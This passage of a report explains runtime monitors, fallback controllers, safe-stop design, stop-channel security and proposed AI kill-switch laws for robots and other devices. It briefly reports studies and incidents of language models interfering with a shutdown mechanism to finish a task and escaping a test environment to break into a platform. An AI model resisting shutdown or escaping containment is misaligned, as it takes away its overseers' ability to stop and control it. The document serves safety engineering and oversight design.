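If there is an obstacle 2 m ahead, the robot reaches it after 1.3 seconds, when the server may have received only one of the three reports. Dropping the requirement for repeated alarms doesn't solve the problem:

| Monitor | Detection | Messages, decision and start of braking | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, three reports at one a second | 3 s | 0.5 s | 5.6 m |
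| Server, one report at one a second | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2.6 m |
| Server, one report at ten a second | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.3 m |
| On the robot, 100 sensor readings a second | 0.01 s | 0.06 s | 0.5 m |

With ten reports a second, the server can stop the robot within the available 2 m if the obstacle is stationary, but not if it is a pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s. In the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to stop, the pedestrian covers 1.5 m and the robot 1.3 m, a total of 2.8 m. Even with a stationary obstacle, an extra second of network delay would use up the whole margin. The monitor on the robot can stop it in a total of 0.57 seconds, which leaves about 0.7 m between the robot and the pedestrian.

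A remote monitor therefore cannot guarantee that a robot will avoid a collision 2 m ahead, so a local monitor has to prevent it. The company could instead slow the robots down, but if the remote monitor waits for three reports, sent one per second, the robots could travel no faster than about 0.55 m/s.

Könighofer and colleagues add that a system that enforces safety has to decide immediately, because it cannot pause its surroundings while it calculates. A monitor that usually decides in 5 milliseconds but occasionally needs two seconds exceeds the time budget. The budget should therefore allow for the longest time each step can take.

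### Handing over to a simpler controller

A drone descending at 1.5 m/s from a height of 30 m needs 20 seconds to land. If the automatic shutdown trips, a fallback controller should take over from the AI and fly the drone until it lands. The fallback controller comes from the Simplex architecture, which belongs to a wider family of designs called *run-time assurance*. These designs check a controller's actions during operation and intervene when necessary.

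A Simplex system has four parts: the AI controller, a verified fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. In each control cycle, perhaps twenty times a second, the AI proposes a command. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the device safe after that command. If so, the switch passes the command to the motors; otherwise, it passes on the fallback controller's command.

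The fallback controller can be much less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the two don't need equivalent functions, because the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety. The delivery robot's fallback might be able to brake, follow a mapped path slowly and park, but not find a customer's door. Engineers can test a program that small far more thoroughly than a neural network.

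### Why the switch has to act early

The monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still succeed. Suppose the fallback controller can only brake. From a speed v, it avoids an obstacle at distance d if

d > v·t + v² / (2a)

where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. For the local monitor in the table, t is 0.07 seconds. On dry pavement a is 3 m/s², so at 1.5 m/s the robot needs

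1.5 × 0.07 + 1.5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 0.48 m

If the switch acts at 0.3 m, the robot hits the obstacle even though the fallback controller works correctly. The controller's *recoverable region* is the set of all combinations of speed and distance from which it can succeed. Control engineers often use a related idea, the *region of attraction*, which is the set of states from which a controller is certain to return the system to stable operation.

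Engineers rarely know this region exactly. If they overestimate it, the switch acts too late, and if they underestimate it, the switch causes further false stops by interrupting an AI that is doing nothing wrong. On ice, for instance, the deceleration a might be only 0.5 m/s², which raises the distance needed to stop from 0.48 to about 2.4 m. A single fixed limit that is safe on ice would make the robot brake for every lamp post within 2.4 m, even when there is no ice.

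One remedy is to let the limit depend on current conditions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a wheeled robot that follows a path. The monitor uses the robot's sideways distance from the path and the difference between its heading and the path's direction. Before the robot drives, engineers divide the possible conditions into sections and calculate a recoverable region for each. While it drives, the monitor combines these regions into one that fits the current conditions. The design also allows several fallback controllers, so that one can take over from another if it would recover the robot faster.

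The researchers tested the system in a simulation based on their equations, in a second simulation with more realistic physics, and on a physical robot whose main controller had learned to imitate recorded driving. The system kept the robot safe from both deliberately introduced faults and the learned controller's mistakes. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the control period. Even the worst-case delay is negligible, since a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 6 mm in that time.

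These times show that the check is fast enough for a small robot, but they do not measure how often it would prevent an accident on a street. The guarantee also depends on equations that assume the wheels never slip sideways, which is why the more realistic simulation and the physical tests matter.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes another way to find the limit. The monitor repeatedly predicts where the backup controller would take the device from its present state, instead of comparing that state with a region that engineers calculated beforehand. If the predicted path is about to become unsafe, the backup takes over. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for aircraft works this way. This method suits devices whose surroundings are too varied for engineers to calculate the region in advance, but each prediction must finish within the time budget.

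### Correcting or blending commands instead of switching

A complete switch is abrupt, so engineers have tried gentler alternatives. One is a *safety filter*, which leaves the AI in control and changes each unsafe command as little as possible. Jäger and colleagues point out that near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off many times a second, which makes the device judder and wears out its motors.

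Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ)·u_AI + σ·u_fallback

Here u is the command to the motors, and σ rises from 0 to 1 as the device approaches danger. This is smoother, but the two commands can cancel out. Suppose the robot is heading for a bollard, and the AI steers left around it while the fallback controller steers right. If the steering commands are equal and opposite, they add up to zero at σ = 0.5, and the robot drives straight into the bollard.

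A switch avoids that problem but can still alternate rapidly between controllers if it returns control to the AI as soon as the danger has passed. The usual solution is to require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away. The fallback controller might take over when the robot's spare stopping distance falls below 0.2 m, and the AI might regain control only when it exceeds 1 m. A minimum time between switches also helps. Returning control this way is acceptable after a brief drift from the path, but not after a trip whose cause is unknown.

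### A standardised example in mobile phones

Mobile networks use a similar arrangement for AI that improves the radio link, with a conventional method as the fallback. 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies, writes the specifications, which cover AI that predicts which radio beam will work best, how the radio channel will change, or where a phone is. 3GPP froze this version, Release 19, after its meetings in December 2025 and has allowed only corrections since, according to Critical Communications Review (2026).

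Radio channel prediction is an example of how the safeguard works. A phone normally measures the channel and reports it to the base station every 40 to 160 milliseconds, as Huang, Wen and Li (2025) explain in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*. In a moving car, the report is soon out of date. An AI model in the phone can instead predict the channel 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead.

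To monitor the model, the phone later measures the real channel and compares it with the prediction. The score is

SGCS = |p · w|² / (‖p‖² · ‖w‖²)

where w is the list of numbers that would have aimed the signal correctly and p is the predicted list. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if w is (1, 0) and p is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.8² = 0.64. (Real lists are longer and use complex numbers.)

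Huang and colleagues describe three ways of reporting the result:

| Mode | What the phone sends | Who calculates the score |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A one-bit warning, if the score stays below a limit for several checks in a row | The phone |
| Type 2 | The prediction and the measured channel | The base station |
| Type 3 | The score, for example as an 8-bit number | The phone |

In all three modes, the base station depends on the phone's own measurements. Type 2 at least lets the base station repeat the calculation, but it uses the most radio capacity, so it is mainly for debugging. If the score is too low, the network can send a small update, return to an earlier model or go back to conventional channel reports.

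In 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the base station, not the phone, starts monitoring a model in the phone and decides what to do about the results. The phone supplies either measurements or calculated scores. If conditions change so that an active AI function no longer applies, the phone reports this but does not switch the function off. The base station should then deactivate or release it, according to 3GPP. If the model runs in the base station, the base station also monitors it, and the phone does not learn of its decisions.

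This division of work suits phones because mistakes do little harm. If the base station switches off a healthy AI function, the conventional method can still do all the work, perhaps with a slower connection. If it switches off a faulty one half a second late, nobody gets hurt. A delivery robot, however, cannot wait for a remote machine's permission to stop. It should be able to stop by itself and need outside permission only to start again.

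The next version, Release 20, is still in preparation. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) lists March 2027 for the protocol freeze and June 2027 for the final freeze. Release 20 adds models split between the phone, which compresses the channel measurements, and the base station, which reconstructs them. Switching off such a model is harder because both sides have to return to the conventional method together.

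### Keeping the AI out of the stop path

The whole stop path needs its own power, processor and credentials, so that it is as separate from the AI as the monitor is. If the AI's computer forwards the server's stop commands to the brakes, a crash of that computer blocks them, and altered software can discard them and report that the robot has stopped.

A separate power supply matters because a short circuit in the AI's computer could otherwise disable the monitor and the brake controller too. Spring-applied brakes reduce this risk because they engage when they lose power. The monitor can follow the same principle as the normally closed circuit of an emergency stop button. A hundred times a second, it sends a signal that permits movement, and the device stops if the signal stops. The drawback is that every failure of the monitor, its wiring or its supply causes a false stop.

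A separate processor is the most independent arrangement but adds weight, cost and power use. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put both parts on one chip and separate them with a *hypervisor*, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The AI runs on Linux in one virtual machine. The other contains the monitor and the fallback controller, and only it reads the sensors and drives the motors. An intruder who takes over the AI's virtual machine can send bad commands but cannot reach the motors directly. The system also switches to the fallback controller when commands arrive too late, which is useful because a neural network's computing time can vary considerably.

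They tested the design on a small rover and on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls unless a motor constantly balances it. In both tests, the fallback controller handled the AI's unsafe behaviour. The pendulum is a good model for the two-legged robot because both need power and fast control to stay safe. But the two halves of the design still share a chip, so a hardware failure or a flaw in the hypervisor could affect both. Putting them on separate chips is a modest expense for a machine that can seriously injure someone.

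The stop path can also be independent of all software. Ree's patent application *Method for Attack Protection in IoT Devices* (2021) describes a circuit that estimates how busy a device's radio is from the device's electricity use, and restricts its communications if that use stays too high. The circuit is meant to work even if an intruder controls all of the device's software. A similar circuit could cut a robot's motor current when it exceeds a fixed limit. The application gives no evidence of how well the method works.

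Separate credentials prevent the AI from using its own access rights to interfere with the stop. The account the AI runs under should not be able to change the monitor's limits, install software on the monitor's chip or sign a command to resume. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports experiments in which some language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Ambiguous instructions may partly explain this, since the rate varied with how clear and strong the instructions were, but some models interfered despite an explicit instruction not to. With separate credentials, the company does not need to know why this happens before it can rely on the stop.

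### Testing a switch that rarely acts

A stop circuit can fail without any visible effect. For example, a robot with a stuck brake relay drives normally until it has to stop. Engineers call this a *dormant failure*, and the only way to find it is to test the circuit.

If dormant failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the circuit has failed by time t after a successful test is about λt. It rises from zero to λT just before the next test, where T is the time between tests. The average is half the final value:

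P ≈ λT / 2

Suppose a stop circuit fails in this way once in 100,000 hours on average. For the 10,000 robots, that gives:

| Time between tests | Chance that the stop fails when needed | Robots without a working stop, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.4% | 438 |
| One month | 0.37% | 37 |
| One day | 0.012% | 1 |

In the earlier example, the fleet has one real fault a day and the monitor misses 5% of them, or about one every 20 days. Failed stop circuits would let through another fault about every 23 days if the circuits were tested yearly, or about every nine months if they were tested monthly. Once tests are monthly, the company gains more from improving the monitor than from testing more often.

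The formula assumes that the test finds every failure. If a daily electronic self-test finds 80% of them, and the rest, such as worn brake linings, appear only in a yearly inspection, the probability is

0.8 × 0.012% + 0.2 × 4.4% ≈ 0.9%

This is worse than a complete test once a month. A complete test feeds a false speed into the monitor while the robot drives slowly through the depot, then checks whether the robot stops within the expected distance.

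False stops have a small benefit, because each one also tests the circuit. At the earlier rate of one per robot every twelve days, the fleet would hardly need other tests. A company that reduces its false stops loses these accidental tests and has to schedule more deliberate ones.

A faulty software update could also disable many stops at once, so the first stage of every rollout that affects the stop path should include a complete test.

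### Staying stopped

A stop needs a *latch*, a mechanism that keeps the device stopped until someone deliberately resets it. Without a latch, the robot that reports 1.9 m/s would brake to a stop and report 0 m/s, which is within the limit. The monitor would clear the deviation, the robot would start moving and exceed the limit again, and the cycle would repeat every few seconds.

The latch should stay set when the computer restarts, because switching a machine off and on again is the first thing many people try. The monitor's chip can store the latched state in memory that keeps its contents without power.

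Resetting the latch should not set the robot moving. Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, requires stop functions to have priority over start functions and says that resetting a stop must not create a hazard. A robot in the delivery fleet would therefore need a separate start command after a reset, so that it doesn't injure someone who resets it while leaning over an open lid.

### Preserving the evidence and restarting

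A restart can also erase the explanation for the trip, because much of what the AI was doing exists only in the computer's working memory. The robot should therefore keep its recorder powered while the motors are off, and save the evidence before anyone restarts it:

- the sensor readings, motor commands and video from before and after the trip
- the AI's inputs and outputs, with the version of its software and model
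- the rule that caused the trip, the value that broke it and the version of the specification
- the times of the deviation, the trip, the stop command and the standstill, with the clock that measured each

A hundred 200-byte records a second take up only 1.2 megabytes a minute. The recorder should store all of this data where the AI cannot change it. The company can also use the recorded times to compare each real stop with its time budget. If braking took 0.9 seconds instead of 0.5, the robot needs new brakes even if the trip was false.

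Before the robot returns to service, the company should know the cause of the trip, or at least have ruled out the dangerous ones. Who may authorise the restart is a separate question, but the conditions can be the same for everyone:

1. A source other than the AI confirms that the deviation has ended. For speeding, this could be a measured run past two marks.
2. Staff have repaired the faulty part, restored the altered software or corrected the specification.
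3. The robot passes a fresh attestation and a complete test of its stop circuit.
4. Someone has checked, in person or by camera, that nobody is touching the robot or standing in its way.

If staff find no cause, the robot should not resume its round. They can collect it or, if its brakes and sensors pass their tests, let the fallback controller drive it to the depot at walking pace or slower. A fault that disappears during a restart may be intermittent, so the robot should run at reduced speed for its first hours back in service, with a lower threshold for stopping again.

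## Who may stop the device and what the law requires

In 2025 the press reported that an iLife A11 robot vacuum cleaner owned by an engineer, Harishankar, was constantly sending logs and other data to its maker. He had not agreed to this, so he blocked the servers that received the data but left the update servers reachable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, the cleaner worked for a while and then would not turn on. Technicians at the service centre found nothing wrong with it. Each time they returned it, it ran for a few days and failed again, until the centre stopped accepting it. Harishankar took it apart and found a command in its logs timestamped at the moment it had stopped working. After he reversed the command and restarted the cleaner, it worked.

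The log entry and the successful repair are good evidence that the command disabled the cleaner, but they do not show why anyone sent it. Harishankar left open whether it was "intentional punishment or automated enforcement". Tom's Hardware concluded that the maker had disabled the cleaner because Harishankar had blocked its data, but published no comment from iLife. The cleaner worked on the service centre's open network and failed at home, which fits that explanation. However, the technicians also reset its software each time, which would have removed the command whatever the reason for it. The maker's server may have disabled any cleaner that stopped reporting, a policy that nobody had explained to the owner.

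Whatever the motive, Harishankar had no say in the rule his cleaner broke. He received no message when it stopped, and he had to take the machine apart to reverse the shutdown. The technicians apparently didn't know about the command either.

### Who has a claim to the switch

Four parties have an interest in whether the device is stopped: the owner, the maker, the operator who runs it day to day, and the state. In a home, the owner and the operator are usually the same person, but a delivery company might own its robots and pay another firm to supervise them.

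| Party | Main interest | Best argument for holding the switch | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Using what they paid for, and privacy | Bears the loss from a false stop and is often the only one present | May override a stop that protects other people |
| Maker | Safe products and limited liability | Knows the design and can spot a defect across every unit sold | May disable devices for commercial reasons |
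| Operator | A safe service with few interruptions | Knows where the device is and what a stop would do there | Loses money on every stop, so may set the limits too loosely |
| State | The safety of people who never chose to be near the device | Can act for bystanders even if the other three object | May stop far more than necessary, or act too late |

These arguments favour dividing the power to stop a device over giving all of it to one party. If the batteries in one production batch of robots overheat, the maker will probably find out first and should be able to take that batch out of service. But the maker doesn't know that one of those robots is crossing a tram track, so the operator's software has to choose where it stops.

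For a pavement robot, an unnecessary stop is usually a smaller mistake than an unsafe restart. Many people can therefore be allowed to stop a single robot, including a passer-by using a button, while only a trained supervisor can restart it. A mistaken remote stop of a hospital ventilator could kill the patient, so nobody outside the hospital should be able to switch it off.

The power to change the specification can be divided too. The maker could set the widest limits the hardware can safely tolerate, and the operator could tighten them but not loosen them. A city could add its own rules, such as a list of streets closed to robots.

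A maker should also keep safety stops separate from commercial ones, such as switching off a device over a missed payment. Owners who suspect that the maker uses the stop channel for business purposes will block it, as Harishankar blocked the data servers, and a safety stop may then not reach the device.

### Notice and appeal

When a device stops, the owner and operator need to know which rule it broke, what value it reported, who or what ordered the stop and how to get the stop reversed. For the speeding robot, the message might read: "Stopped at 14:03. Reported speed 1.9 m/s, limit 1.5 m/s. Automatic stop; a supervisor must inspect the robot before restart." The device should store the same message where a repair technician will find it. With such a message, the iLife technicians would not have kept returning a cleaner that was about to fail again.

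The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the US House, contains a more formal procedure for government orders to AI companies. A company that receives an order would have to tell users about it, as far as practicable, and explain how it might affect them. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill would give users no right of appeal.

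Shutting a device down before hearing the owner's objection is sensible where it is safe for the device to stand still. But five days is a long time for someone whose powered wheelchair has stopped. Owners need a faster way to challenge a shutdown, such as an independent test within a day, and a replacement device if the test takes longer.

### The stop channel as a target

A channel that can stop 10,000 robots gives the same power to anyone who takes it over. An intruder could halt the whole fleet at rush hour and demand a ransom, or stop one robot in a quiet street and steal its parcel. The Indian Express (2026) reports a similar worry that kill switches in AI software could give hackers another way in. On the iLife cleaner, Harishankar found that a debugging interface with full control of the software had no password, and he easily got around the maker's makeshift barrier.

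The company can sign its commands the same way the robots sign their reports, and include the number of the robot each command is for. The robot might accept a stop command up to a minute old, because a late stop is usually better than none. It should reject a "resume" command more than a few seconds old, because someone may have reached into the robot since a supervisor last checked.

**Two-person approval.** A signature does not help if the intruder has taken over an employee's account. Suppose five employees can order a fleet-wide stop, and each has a 1% chance of losing control of their account during a year. If one approval is enough, the chance that an intruder gains the power to stop the fleet is

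1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If the command needs two approvals, the intruder needs at least two of the five accounts, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.1%

This is about fifty times lower, but only if the accounts fail independently. One fake login page might fool several employees on the same morning. Approval also takes time, so the company should require it only for commands to many robots. A single supervisor should be able to stop a single robot immediately.

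The company can also limit how many robots one command reaches. The robots have to enforce this limit, because an intruder who controls the server can remove any limit stored there. But each robot receives only its own command and cannot count the others. One solution is to divide the fleet into 200 groups of 50 and give each group its own key, so that a stolen key can stop at most 50 robots. The company then has to store the keys separately, or an intruder may steal all 200 together.

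Limiting the rate of stops is simpler but slows the response to an emergency. If at most 50 robots can stop in a minute and staff notice the intruder after ten minutes, the intruder has stopped 500 robots instead of 10,000. But a genuine fleet-wide stop would take 200 minutes. The company could keep a separate fleet-wide key offline that requires two people to use, and each robot would still enforce its own hard limits.

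An operator must also be able to limit a shutdown command to the devices it is meant for. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* describes how the US government used an export-control order in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic could not separate US users from the others, so it had to disable access for everyone. A delivery company with a single switch for its whole fleet would have the same problem if one city ordered the robots off its pavements.

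A local override should let someone standing beside the robot stop it without a network connection, and move it after a remote stop. If an intruder uses the company's server to stop the robot on a tram track, a passer-by needs to be able to move it before the company recovers the server. The override might release the brakes so that people can push the robot, while leaving the motors and the AI off, but it should not unlock the lid.

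Owners can also use local access to defeat a stop. According to NEPIC, a remote switch for a local device works only if it can reach the device and the user does not tamper with it. Harishankar eventually ran his cleaner without the maker's servers. That may be harmless for a cleaner, but an owner's ability to do this is another reason to build the hard limits into any device that can injure people.

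### What the law requires

None of the following laws and proposals requires a device to stop automatically when its reports depart from a specification.

| Law or proposal | Status at the start of December 2026 | Automatic detection | AI running in a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duty applies later | Not required | Covered if the AI is high-risk |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Alerts to a supervisor for autonomous mobile machines | Covered |
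| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Not required | Rarely covered |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | Bill, fast-track attempt failed in the Senate | Sponsor describes only an ability to stop | Depends on the meaning of "advanced" |
| California executive order | Orders a study | No duty yet | Concerns advanced AI systems |
| Proposed UK amendment | Not law; the government has rejected calls for a kill switch | Not required | Possibly covered |

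### European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Because the duty is to make stopping possible, a company could comply by having a person watch a screen and press the button. But the delivery fleet sends 10,000 reports every second, so a person could watch it only with software that picks out the deviations.

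The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The second group is more relevant to devices. A robot maker should check how the amended Act applies to machinery, because machinery also has its own regulation.

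The Machinery Regulation comes closer to requiring an automatic stop. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This limit resembles an expected-behaviour specification, but the regulation lets the maker decide how to enforce it.

For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also requires, where relevant, a function that lets a supervisor stop or start the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, and it must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The alert requires some automatic detection, but a person can still decide whether to stop the machine. Control systems must also withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, which is relevant to the security of the stop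 channel.

A delivery robot would normally count as machinery, but the iLife cleaner would not, because the regulation excludes household appliances that other EU product laws cover.

EU authorities can also order the withdrawal of a high-risk AI system in some circumstances, under Article 79(5) of the AI Act, which NEPIC cites. It is unclear how this would work if the AI runs on a server outside the EU. If the AI runs on board a robot in the EU, the authorities could at least reach the machine.

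### The US proposals

US law does not require AI companies to keep a way of shutting off their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). On 23 July 2026, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths. The company would operate the switch, and the government would have no direct access to its servers (Anadolu Agency, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*).

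The bill's sponsors argue that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and Lieu gives controlling transport systems as an example. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they cite the export order against Anthropic as an awkward use of a law written for another purpose. They also cite an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

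The export order is the better argument for the bill, because the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the break-in began in such a test with an unreleased model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) says that the government would still depend on the cooperation of private companies. The bill does provide for audits and on-site inspections, so officials could check whether a company had obeyed an order.

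The bill targets frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. It covers AI developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, but only if the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The definition of an AI system includes hardware, so the bill could cover devices. A small model that runs only on a delivery robot's own chip would meet none of these conditions, but a very large robotaxi company might meet them. The Secretary would review the definitions every year.

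A government order could still affect the robots indirectly if they depend on a frontier model on another company's server. The bill directs the Secretary to consider requiring a switch to a backup system in such cases, but does not itself guarantee that switch. The delivery company may not get compensation either. NEPIC quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let Anthropic suspend a service that the law prohibits without being liable for the customer's losses.

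On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If Congress does not pass it by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The AI Emergency Button Act would also leave the kill switch with the companies. Its Senate sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, said that anyone selling "an advanced AI model" in the United States would need to provide one. On 16 September he tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and software that checks prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy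 replied that another study could cause more delay.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Paul's objection blocked only the shortcut, and that Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. Paul's concern about scope is reasonable for devices, because a general duty to fit a kill switch could apply to both ventilators and robots, which need different safe states.

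In an order of 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert panel to write an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems. The order does not require any company to fit one. About two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made such switches compulsory, according to the Indian Express.

The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory kill switches, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the states may move faster.

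### The British objection

A UK member of Parliament proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system or the data centre running it. According to NEPIC, the government would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to endanger life or cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. NEPIC's description includes no threshold for computing cost or revenue, so a delivery fleet controlled by an intruder might qualify. Existing export controls would not directly stop a British company from using British AI at home.

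The government has rejected calls for a kill switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the objection that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent AI built in the United States. This objection is serious for a model running on foreign servers but much weaker for a delivery robot in Leeds, because officials there can order the local operator to stop the robot, or have someone press its stop button, wherever its AI was developed.
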